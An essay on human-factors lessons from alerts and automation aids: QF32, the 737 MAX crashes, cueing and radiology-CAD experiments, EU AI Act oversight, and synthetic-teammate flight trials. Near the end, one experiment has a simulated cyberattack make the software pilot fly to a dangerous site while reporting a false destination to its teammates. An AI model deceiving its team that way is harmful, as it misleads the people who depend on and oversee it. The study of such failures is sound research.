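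By 6 December 2010, the engine manufacturer, Rolls-Royce, had installed software across the fleet that detects a broken shaft from temperature changes and a sudden slowing of the compressor. The software shuts off the fuel before the disc can burst and displays a new alert, "ENG FAIL-SHAFT FAILURE". This is a good remedy for that failure, but it would not help pilots understand damage from debris released in some other way.

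### Finding out what still worked

After the checklists, the pilots spent seven minutes on the status page, which lists the systems that no longer work and the limits on the rest of the flight. For about half an hour after starting the auxiliary power unit, they chose which system pages to view instead of relying on the ones ECAM selected. They later said that by the end of this period they had begun to understand how the engine failure had affected the aircraft. System pages show the condition of the equipment, and designers of control-room displays have taken this approach further.

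The captain, Richard de Crespigny, gives a more dramatic account in his book *QF32* (2012). He writes that he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and concentrated on what still worked. The ATSB's evidence is consistent with this. It shows which pages the pilots opened, and the pilots told investigators that they wanted to know what damage had occurred and what still functioned. But without a voice recording, the account of the moment he changed his approach depends on his memory.

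Besides using the screens, the pilots tested how the aircraft responded. They flew it by hand before leaving the holding pattern and checked again each time they changed its configuration for landing.

The pilots also had to check that the runway was long enough. A computer program calculated the landing distance by multiplying the normal distance by a factor for each failed system. It added a safety margin because an average pilot lands less precisely than the ideal procedure requires. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied this margin to every factor. The pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, so the program applied the margin nine times for a single landing and gave no result. The aircraft was 41 tonnes over that weight. When the pilots entered the real weight, the program applied the margin only once and calculated that they could stop with 100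 metres to spare. They stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

Like the alerts, the program treated each failure separately. When there were many failures, it produced the absurd result that a heavier aircraft needed less runway. The ATSB found the method too conservative when several systems had failed.

Once the aircraft had stopped, the pilots switched off the engines and most of the cockpit screens went blank. The fire commander then told them that engine 1 was still running. Damaged wiring left them unable to shut it down, and it ran for about three hours until firefighters stopped it with foam. ECAM was set to withhold some messages until five minutes after the last engine stopped, so the pilots could not see them while engine 1 ran. No one on board was hurt.

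Flight 32 had five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual three because two check captains were on board. The ATSB thought the normal crew would probably have responded similarly, although the flight might have taken longer.

### One faulty reading on the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were new Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each, the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, read far too high. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had prepared for such a failure. It relies on the preliminary accident reports and does not judge the pilots' actions.

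On the Lion Air flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. A high angle of attack can mean that the wing is about to stall, or lose lift, so the captain's control column shook as a warning. The captain's displays also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's, which set off the alerts "IAS DISAGREE" (for indicated airspeed) and "ALT DISAGREE". None of these alerts identified the faulty sensor.

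The same reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. It pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS could activate when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it needed a high reading from only one sensor. It stopped if the pilots used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, but it acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. On the Lion Air flight, it moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes.

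A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down after it had done so several times. The captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, switched it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew finished the flight with manual trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the two disagree alerts and a warning light for the pressure in another system, which were all symptoms of the fault rather than its cause.

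### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. The FAA's guidance permitted such assumptions, and Boeing made them for all its models.

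On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be.

Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and no disagree alerts appeared. On the accident flights, the pilots had to recognise the stabiliser problem among several others. The test therefore showed how people respond to a moving stabiliser, but not whether they would notice it and give it priority in a real sensor failure.

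Boeing maintained that crews should have diagnosed the problem quickly and followed the longstanding procedure, according to *Safety board*, a September 2019 Associated Press story by Koenig and Krisher. The earlier Lion Air crew provides some support for this, since they did find the cutout switches. But they found them only after repeated movements, and Boeing had assumed an immediate response. The NTSB notes that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

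The Ethiopian crash also suggests that naming the fault would not have been enough. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But by then the nose was already trimmed too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

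The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and other manufacturers to reassess their airliners, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Its last two recommendations were that the FAA set standards for diagnostic tools that make failure messages clearer and better prioritised, and require airliners to have such tools.

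The NTSB describes a similar problem on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Its airspeed probes were blocked, but French investigators found that the series of messages on the screen did not help the crew diagnose this quickly or find the right procedure.

### Why the outcomes differed

On Flight 32, the right decision was usually to believe the alerts. They described real faults, and the pilots could work through them because the aircraft remained controllable and the autopilot still worked. On the MAX, a false reading made the control column shake to warn of a stall that was not happening, and an automatic system was acting on the same reading. The pilots had only minutes to disregard some of what they saw and felt. A crew cannot tell from a list of alerts which of these situations they are in.

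The MAX also had a suitable category and procedure for the most urgent problem, the runaway stabiliser. The warning failed mainly at the last of the five steps from hazard to understanding. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem from the stabiliser's movement, but had not checked whether they could while other alerts were going off. On Flight 32, the warning failed at an earlier step, because ECAM had no way to represent the event that connected the faults.

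### The case for predefined alerts

Neither case shows that airlines would be safer without predefined alerts. Most faults probably affect one system and have a known remedy. Engineers can work out and test that remedy in advance, without time pressure, and pilots can practise it. A fixed message also means the same thing to every crew.

When the FAA revised its alerting rule in 2010, it argued that combined messages, sounds and vibrations were better at getting pilots' attention and helping them decide what to do than the separate coloured lights airliners used to have. Even on Flight 32, the checklists gave the pilots an orderly way to deal with a very large number of faults and helped them land safely.

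Accident reports cannot show what share of faults the alerts handle well, because they leave out the many flights on which a pilot followed a checklist and landed normally. If a computer suggests a common cause for several alerts and is wrong, pilots may dismiss a fault that needs its own response. This is a reason to show the suggestion alongside the individual alerts rather than in place of them.

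### What US rules require

US certification rules already require alerts to be understandable when several occur together, and to give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. The U.S. Department of Transportation says a manufacturer may have to demonstrate likely combinations of simultaneous alerts. The requirements date from 2010, before the MAX entered service, and as of February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendment to the alerting rule since November 2010.

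In December 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required major changes in how the FAA certifies airliners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Since 27 December 2022, one section, now *Flight crew alerting* in the U.S. Code, has barred the FAA from certifying a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their actions. Designs whose makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020 are exempt.

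The U.S. Code has separate provisions for the MAX, with deadlines that run from the date when the FAA certifies another version, the 737-10. One year after that date, every new MAX must have certain safety enhancements to receive an airworthiness certificate. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The enhancements include a way to shut off a stall warning, and a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system that estimates the angle from other measurements. The estimate should help when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, because the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong.

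These changes address the failure that led to the MAX crashes. The general requirement to help crews prioritise is weaker than the NTSB's request for diagnostic tools. On Flight 32, ECAM distinguished levels of alert and ranked the checklists, so it would probably meet that requirement even though it could not show the crew that one event had caused the faults.

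## Experiments on aids that mark only the expected targets

The usual defence of an aid that covers a limited list of hazards is that a person will catch the rest. Uber relied on its operator to catch what the software missed, and Boeing relied on pilots to recognise a moving stabiliser. Accident reports leave out the times when this works, but experimenters can measure how often it does. They give people an aid that marks some targets but never marks a certain other target, then compare how many people find the unmarked target with and without the aid.

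### The unmarked nuclear device

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people played army scouts. Eight were civilians from the University of Illinois and eight were Army personnel. Each sat in a small room with hilly virtual terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view.

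On each trial, the scouts looked for a tank, a soldier or a land mine, without knowing which it would be. The display marked every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. It used an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a frame once the target came into view. These cues were never wrong. On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or soldier. The display never marked the device, but the experimenters told the scouts that reporting it took priority, and they made it contrast more with the terrain than the other targets did.

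The scouts found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device on 72 percent of trials when it was near an unmarked soldier, but on only 53 percent when it was near a marked tank. Army personnel and civilians showed the same pattern. The arrow clearly helped with the targets it marked, since scouts found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones and about as accurately.

The arrow explains only part of the problem. It marked neither soldiers nor nuclear devices, and the devices were easier to see and more important. But the scouts missed more than a quarter of the devices near soldiers and hardly any of the soldiers. This was probably because a soldier was the target on 30 percent of trials, while a device appeared on only 10 percent.

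The 19-point gap between 72 and 53 percent may also misstate the arrow's effect. The marked object was always a tank and the unmarked one was always a soldier, so tanks may have drawn more attention even without the arrow. Yeh and colleagues did not measure how easily people find an unmarked tank. Each trial also ended as soon as the scout reported one object, so a scout who reported the tank first could not keep searching, whereas a real scout could.

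The experiment therefore measured whether people found the device before they found the other target. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses a standard model of visual search that helps explain why an arrow would affect this. If a person checks objects one at a time and stops at the target, the average search time is

T = a + tN/2

where N is the number of objects, t is the time needed to check one, and a is the time needed to respond. The person checks half the objects on average. With a cue that is always right, the person checks only one, so T = a + t. If there are 40 objects and each takes a quarter of a second, the checking time falls from five seconds to a quarter of a second. All of this saving comes from objects that the person no longer checks, and an unmarked hazard may be one of them.

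Under this model, a scout who looks at objects in random order has a 50 percent chance of checking the nuclear device before the soldier, and one who follows the arrow to the tank never checks the device. The real scouts found the device more often than the model predicts in both cases, presumably because it stood out and was close to the other target, so they could notice it without checking everything.

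### Later cueing experiments

The aid in that experiment never made a mistake, so people had good reason to follow it. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) again found that cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. The strength of this effect depended on the cues' reliability, which suggests that trust in the aid plays a part.

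Warden ran three experiments: one on a wide desktop screen, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in a moving virtual scene. People searched for a routine target, sometimes with a cue, but no cue ever marked a rarer, more important target. Cues improved the search for routine targets in all three settings. People also followed cues that pointed to the wrong object.

The evidence on the important unmarked target was weaker. Warden reports only a trend towards attentional tunneling, in which people concentrate on one source of information for so long that they miss something elsewhere. The trend is in the same direction as the earlier result, but the weaker evidence is a reason not to treat a 19-point loss as typical.

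### Unexpected findings in medical images

Radiologists face a similar problem. A chest scan for lung cancer also shows the heart, the bones and some breast tissue, but software that looks for lung nodules reports nothing about most of what the scan shows.

Even without software, radiologists can miss large things they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on breast imaging and AI, describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83 percent of the radiologists missed it.

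Radiologists can miss medically important abnormalities that they are not looking for. In one experiment, 50 radiologists read chest scans for lung cancer, and the final scan contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Two thirds of them did not detect the mass, and 30 percent missed enlarged lymph nodes in the same scan. When another 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3 percent missed the mass and 10 percent missed the lymph nodes. Experience did not predict which radiologists would miss these abnormalities.

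Being asked about lung cancer was enough to draw these readers' attention away, even without an aid. This matters when judging a tool, because its effect is the difference between the miss rates with and without it. If two thirds of readers would overlook a breast mass anyway, a lung-nodule tool can at most make the remaining third overlook it too.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) ran an experiment on computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places in an image. They tracked the eye movements of 47 people without medical training as they searched for a target in a noisy picture. Some of them had a simulated CAD system that marked 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the harmless objects.

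In the first experiment, the marks improved performance overall, but people with CAD missed unmarked targets more often than people without CAD missed equivalent ones. In the second, the marks indicated what an object was instead of where the target might be. These marks had no benefit, but they also didn't significantly increase the number of unmarked targets people missed. In both experiments, people with CAD looked at a smaller share of the picture, so looking at less of it did not always lead to more misses.

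Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect with mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). People were more likely to misidentify a mass if it lay outside the CAD mark. Earlier research had shown that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, as unanticipated hazards usually are. But when Kunar and colleagues asked people using CAD to search for a range of targets, rarity made no measurable difference.

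### Wrong marks, missing marks and findings outside the tool's scope

The targets that CAD left unmarked in those experiments were not unanticipated hazards, because CAD was designed to find targets of that kind. An accuracy test of a lung-nodule tool would count a missed nodule or a marked but harmless blood vessel as an error. But the tool is working correctly if it leaves a breast mass unmarked, because it was not designed to find one.

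Many experiments on automation bias test what people do when the aid gives a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

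| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, so these figures do not show how often a real product misleads radiologists. They also cover only cases where the AI made a suggestion, and a tool makes none about a finding outside its scope.

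Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also studied wrong AI output. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the vessel wall) in 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. This design tests whether a false mark misleads a radiologist, so it cannot show whether someone looking for aneurysms with AI would miss a tumour.

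Experiments in which an aid fails to mark a target come closer to the case of an unexpected target. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 to 39 percent, and readers looked at the images less often and for shorter periods.

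These readers had some reason to rely on the missing mark, since the AI was supposed to find breast cancer. If they had known that it did not look for a particular condition, they might have searched for that condition as carefully as before, because a missing mark would not have been evidence about it. Or they might have forgotten the tool's limits under time pressure. An experiment on cancers within the tool's scope cannot show which of these would happen.

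AI can still improve performance on the findings it covers. According to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, AI made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas. This improvement is compatible with the fall from 71 to 39 percent, because AI usually flags the cancer.

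A rough calculation shows how the two results can both hold. Suppose an AI tool misses one cancer in ten, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers it misses. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine tenths would offset. But the tool never marks a finding outside its scope, so if it makes readers even slightly worse at noticing that finding, no gain on marked cases offsets the loss.

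### Why people miss what the aid leaves unmarked

One explanation is that the mark draws attention away from everything else. In Radiology Today, the radiologist Bruno suggests that when a reader finds one abnormality and misses another, the first may have captured their attention in a similar way. He points out that in eye-tracking studies, radiologists keep searching after the first find but still miss abnormalities they have looked at directly.

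People might also stop searching too early. Siegel, quoted in the same magazine, gives the example of a doctor who finds a lung tumour, assumes it explains the patient's chest pain, and misses a perforated ulcer, the real emergency. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe's finding that people with CAD looked at less of the picture fits this explanation.

Reading times fit that explanation less well. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking experiment on colon scans. CAD led readers to polyps sooner, but they then spent longer interpreting the scans. In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie reported, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. However, they may have spent the extra time examining the marks rather than searching more widely.

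A third possibility is that people take the absence of a mark to mean "all clear". If so, they should miss more even when there are no marks on the image to distract them, and changing their beliefs about the aid should change how much they miss. Some evidence supports the second prediction. In experiments with CAD on mammograms, a strong warning about its drawbacks reduced people's over-reliance on it, although the marks stayed the same. Yeh's finding that the effect of cues depended on their reliability is also consistent with this prediction.

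This explanation also fits the finding that readers spent less time looking at mammograms with a cancer the AI hadn't flagged, but if the AI had marked something else in the same image, that mark could have had the same effect. All three things probably happen, in proportions that depend on the task.

A better test would have radiologists read the same chest scan, containing a breast mass, under three conditions: with no tool, with a lung-nodule tool that marks nothing, and with one that marks a nodule. If they missed the mass more often with the tool that marks nothing than with no tool, that would suggest they take the absence of marks to mean the scan is normal. If they missed it even more often when the tool marked a nodule, either the mark was distracting them or they were stopping once they had found something. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations by showing whether the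 radiologists who missed the mass had looked at it.

### What might reduce the misses

A warning has to be strong to reduce over-reliance. In the first CAD experiment on warnings, telling people beforehand about the system's benefits or drawbacks had no effect. Stronger instructions about the drawbacks did reduce over-reliance, and the result was similar when targets were rarer.

Giving radiologists a broader search task seems to help more. Of those looking for lung nodules, 66 percent missed the breast mass, compared with 3 percent of those looking for a wider range of abnormalities. The two groups were different people, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A hospital can broaden the task without changing the software, but reading the scans will take longer.

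Experimenters have also tried to reduce missed secondary findings in a laboratory version of the task that used no aid. People memorised some specific targets, such as a particular rabbit, and some general ones, such as any vehicle. They missed about a third of the general targets. Reminders made little difference, and neither did asking for separate answers about the specific and general targets on each trial. Making people confirm on a checklist whether each target was present reduced the errors considerably, but it also made the search much slower. Such a checklist suits known hazards that the tool does not cover, but it cannot include hazards that nobody has thought of.

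Radiologists could read each image before seeing the AI's marks. This would keep the marks from steering the first search but give up some of the time the AI saves. It would not prevent the misses that come from being asked to look for only one thing, because the 50 radiologists who were looking for lung cancer had no marks either.

The software could also state its scope on the screen, for example "Checked for lung nodules only". This would correct a reader who thought the tool had checked everything. But since a mild explanation of CAD's drawbacks did not help, a small line that looks the same on every scan may not help much. The line would probably work better if it named something specific for the reader to check, such as the breast tissue.

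*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* suggests that AI could reduce these misses by highlighting all the anomalies it detects. This would help with anomalies the AI can recognise. But users could miss more of the others, because the more kinds of anomaly a tool marks, the more reasonable it seems to assume that an unmarked area is clear.

Changing how the marks look may help a little. In the 1998 experiment, scouts found more of the nuclear devices near soldiers when the display's symbols stayed aligned with the landscape as the scouts turned their heads. It was unclear whether this also helped near tanks, and the same display made the scouts less accurate at telling friend from foe. Warden also cites earlier research in which unreliable cues worked better when they pointed to a general area rather than a precise location. Marking a region leaves the person some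 searching to do, which may be useful when the aid's list of targets is incomplete.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act writes the person's role as a backstop into law by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, to monitor them with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to remain aware of automation bias.

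The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

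The experiments support expecting overseers to catch some of what a system misses, but not to do so reliably. The scouts found about half of the nuclear devices near marked tanks, and the median reader found 39 percent of the cancers that the AI did not flag. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is sensible, but mild warnings had only a weak effect, which suggests that a paragraph in the user manual will not fulfil it.

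The quoted phrase is also about how the AI system performs. A lung-nodule tool that does not mark a breast mass is working as expected, so an overseer could monitor it perfectly and still miss the mass. The requirement that overseers understand the system's limitations is more relevant, because the tool's limited scope is one of them. To test whether that understanding is enough, a provider could include findings outside the tool's scope among its test images and compare how many of those findings overseers report with and without the tool.

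## The synthetic teammate experiments

A tool that looks for lung nodules can only leave a breast mass unmarked. A machine that exchanges messages with people could tell them more, if it passed on the right information at the right time. Between 2011 and 2016, researchers in Arizona and at the US Air Force Research Laboratory built and tested a "synthetic teammate", a software pilot that worked with two people in a flight simulator. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared it with human pilots.

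### The task and the teams

The three-member team flies a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera, which needs a certain speed and altitude for each picture. For every target, the navigator sends the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer agree on how fast and how high to fly, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good.

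Team members communicate only by text chat. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets. The team starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses some for alarms, missed targets and slow photography.

The software ran on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory and reasoning. It had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still could not handle everything people typed, so the researchers gave its human partners templates. The navigator's template used five short sentences to give a waypoint's name, type, speed limit, altitude limit and radius. The instructions warned against misspellings and abbreviations such as "A", which could mean airspeed or altitude. They also advised putting everything in one message, because the pilot might apply an altitude limit to the wrong waypoint if the photographer wrote to it between two halves of the navigator's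 message.

Thirty teams flew five missions each. Ten teams had the software as pilot and ten had a human novice. In the other ten, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script of well-timed questions that led the pilot's teammates to share what they knew.

The experimenters also introduced "roadblocks", such as a target that was not in the plan. The members could photograph it only if they passed its details to one another in time. An earlier experiment had used breaks in communication as roadblocks, but those went largely unnoticed because people expect delays in text chat.

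### Pushing and pulling information

Team members push information when they send it before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. A pilot who pulls information only has to notice that it is missing, but a navigator who pushes the altitude limit has to know that the pilot will need it soon and does not have it yet. This knowledge of other people's tasks comes from a shared mental model.

People do not ask about dangers they do not suspect, so a machine usually has to report an unanticipated hazard without being asked. The caretaker in the boiler room, for example, has no reason to ask about the draught in the flue.

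The table gives average results for the three kinds of team. The message counts are per mission.

| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Status updates volunteered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
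| Questions about others' status, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams with the software volunteered more than twice as many status updates as they asked questions, and they asked fewer questions than either kind of human team. These counts do not show what Cooke and colleagues conclude, that teams with the software pulled more than they pushed. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), a summary of the group's research, repeats the conclusion but also notes that the all-human teams pushed and pulled more. It is more accurate to say that teams with the software exchanged less information.

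In novice teams, the number of questions about status fell by almost half between the first mission and the fifth, which suggests that members were learning to send information before anyone asked. In teams with the software, the number hardly changed, but it had started low and so had less room to fall.

The teams with an expert pilot asked the most questions and performed best, so the results do not show that pulling information (asking for it) is bad. The expert's questions were useful because they came when someone was about to need the answer. Choosing that moment takes the same knowledge of the task as pushing information (sending it before anyone asks).

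### Targets and roadblocks

Cooke and colleagues report scores rather than the number of photographs. The efficiency score starts at 1,000 and loses one point for each second spent within a target's radius and 200 points for a bad or missed picture. Teams with the software scored 46 points lower than novice teams, which is equivalent to spending 46 more seconds at each target or having nearly one more bad or missed picture for every four targets.

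The mission scores look better for the software. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that teams with the software scored as well as the novice teams. This is a little generous, because an experiment with only ten teams of each kind could easily have missed a modest difference. The software also stopped responding to its partners in four missions, and the researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates. This keeps technical faults out of the comparison, but anyone relying on such a pilot would have to deal with them.

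Teams with an expert pilot had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that novice teams had, and seven times the odds of teams with the software. Teams with the software overcame about 40 percent of their roadblocks, which implies, given those odds, a little over 50 percent for novice teams and about 80 percent for expert teams. The difference between novice teams and teams with the software was not statistically significant.

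In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) examined how the teams had responded to the roadblocks, particularly which members told which others about the new target. Teams with the software did significantly worse on this measure than the all-human teams.

### What held the software's teams back

The researchers mostly blame the software's lack of a model of its teammates' needs. The software had rules for getting the information it needed to fly, but according to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, it had very little understanding of its partners' tasks. The expert teams' success supports this explanation, because the experimenter in the pilot's seat used a limited range of messages, much as the software did, but timed them to suit the others.

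The comparison does not rule out poor language skills as the explanation, because the expert could read whatever the others typed. Before the experiment, the software had flown 120 test runs with simple software partners and scored 889, well above the average human pilot. With people, it scored 608, almost a third lower. It could evidently fly the aircraft, but something about working with people reduced its score. Unusual wording is an obvious possible cause, but people also send messages late, forget them or change their minds.

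The software may also have changed how the people communicated. An earlier experiment tested the effect of merely believing that the pilot was software. All 20 teams had a human pilot, but in half of them the partners were told that the pilot was software. The partners who were told this planned less and handled targets less efficiently than the others, although mission scores were almost the same (256 and 259). They also made more suggestions (696 against 511), but this difference was not statistically reliable overall. The deception was weak, because 90 percent of these partners later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the wording of the question may have prompted some of them to say so. If this weak deception had some effect, the templates and the software's real mistakes could have had a larger one.

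All three causes probably contributed, but the experiments cannot show how much each mattered. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of earlier research, attributes poor results on roadblocks to the software's lack of anticipation and coordination. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Researchers could test it by giving the software the expert's script without changing its language skills. If its teams then performed nearly as well as the expert teams, timing was the main problem.

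Such a script would not be a general model of the partners. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* distinguishes agents that respond to people by preprogrammed rules from more advanced ones that form their own model of what people know and intend. Preprogrammed rules may be enough for a flight to photograph a target, because the designers know who will need which number. They are much less useful for an unanticipated hazard, because nobody could specify in advance who would need to know about it.

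The roadblocks are a limited test for the same reason. They surprised the teams, but the experimenters had written them, and a new target has a name, a speed limit and an altitude limit like any other, so it fits a category the software already had. The roadblocks therefore test whether a team can pass on familiar information in unfamiliar circumstances, as an unforeseen combination of known events requires, but not whether software could report something it had no category for.

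### Display failures, pilot errors and an attack

In a later experiment, the researchers made the equipment and the software pilot fail. Twenty teams flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. A trained experimenter imitated the pilot so that each failure would happen on schedule.

In an automation failure, the pilot or the photographer lost part of a display and had to get the information from someone else. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood its teammates or did not anticipate what they needed. For example, it asked again for information that a teammate had already sent, or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly to a site known to be dangerous while reporting a different destination.

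As the missions went on, the teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they did poorly against the attack. The failures varied in difficulty from mission to mission, which may explain part of the trend. Still, it makes sense that the teams handled automation failures best and the attack worst. People can see that a display is missing a number, and they know which number to ask for. When the pilot misunderstands something, its partners have to notice from its behaviour. During the attack, the pilot sent false messages, so its partners had to doubt what it told them.

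In one team that performed badly, the navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure, and the photographer may not have noticed the attack. A team that performed well exchanged more messages during every failure and overcame them all, including the attack. The two teams were chosen as illustrations, and their messages do not show whether communicating more caused the success.

The attack is closer to an unanticipated hazard than a new target is, because the team's normal source of information was wrong and no routine message revealed the error. But each team faced the attack only once, late in a long and difficult mission, so fatigue and workload may have worsened the result.

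### Measuring a shared mental model when one member is software

Researchers usually measure shared mental models by testing each person and comparing the answers. In the experiment with a supposed software pilot, people rated how closely related pairs of terms such as "altitude", "fuel" and "focus" were. The experimenters turned each person's ratings into a network and calculated what proportion of its links also appeared in a teammate's network. They also compared each network with a reference network for the task. Neither measure differed between people who thought the pilot was software and people who thought it was human.

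All the pilots in that experiment could fill in the ratings. For a program, researchers could instead extract a similar network from its rules, but a link between "altitude" and "focus" in the program need not have the same role as that link in a photographer's mind. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, therefore distinguish people's mental models, a machine's representations, and whether their actions fit together. Only the fit between actions can be observed directly in both people and machines.

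Their review of earlier research describes several ways to get closer to the other two. Scheutz and colleagues (2017) wrote goals, roles and beliefs into a robot's software so that people could inspect them. Seo and colleagues (2021) used team members' actions in simulated healthcare scenarios to infer whether the members' mental models differed. This method requires a detailed model of the task and of how each member would normally act, and such a model is least likely to be available when something unforeseen happens.

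Cooke and colleagues instead use a theory called interactive team cognition, which treats a team's communication as its thinking. Researchers can therefore measure that thinking from the message log, without testing what anyone knows. One measure, determinism, is how much the pattern of who sent a message in each minute repeats, from 0 percent (never) to 100 percent (perfectly). In three example teams, determinism was 52 percent with the software pilot, 34 percent with a novice and 47 percent with an expert. The researchers interpret these values as signs of rigid, unstable and suitably flexible coordination, respectively.

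Message logs are convenient for comparing teams because they record people and programs in the same way. But the high figure for the software's team came partly from minutes when nobody sent a message. Without reading the messages, a researcher could not tell whether three members were silent because they understood one another perfectly or because none of them had noticed the problem.

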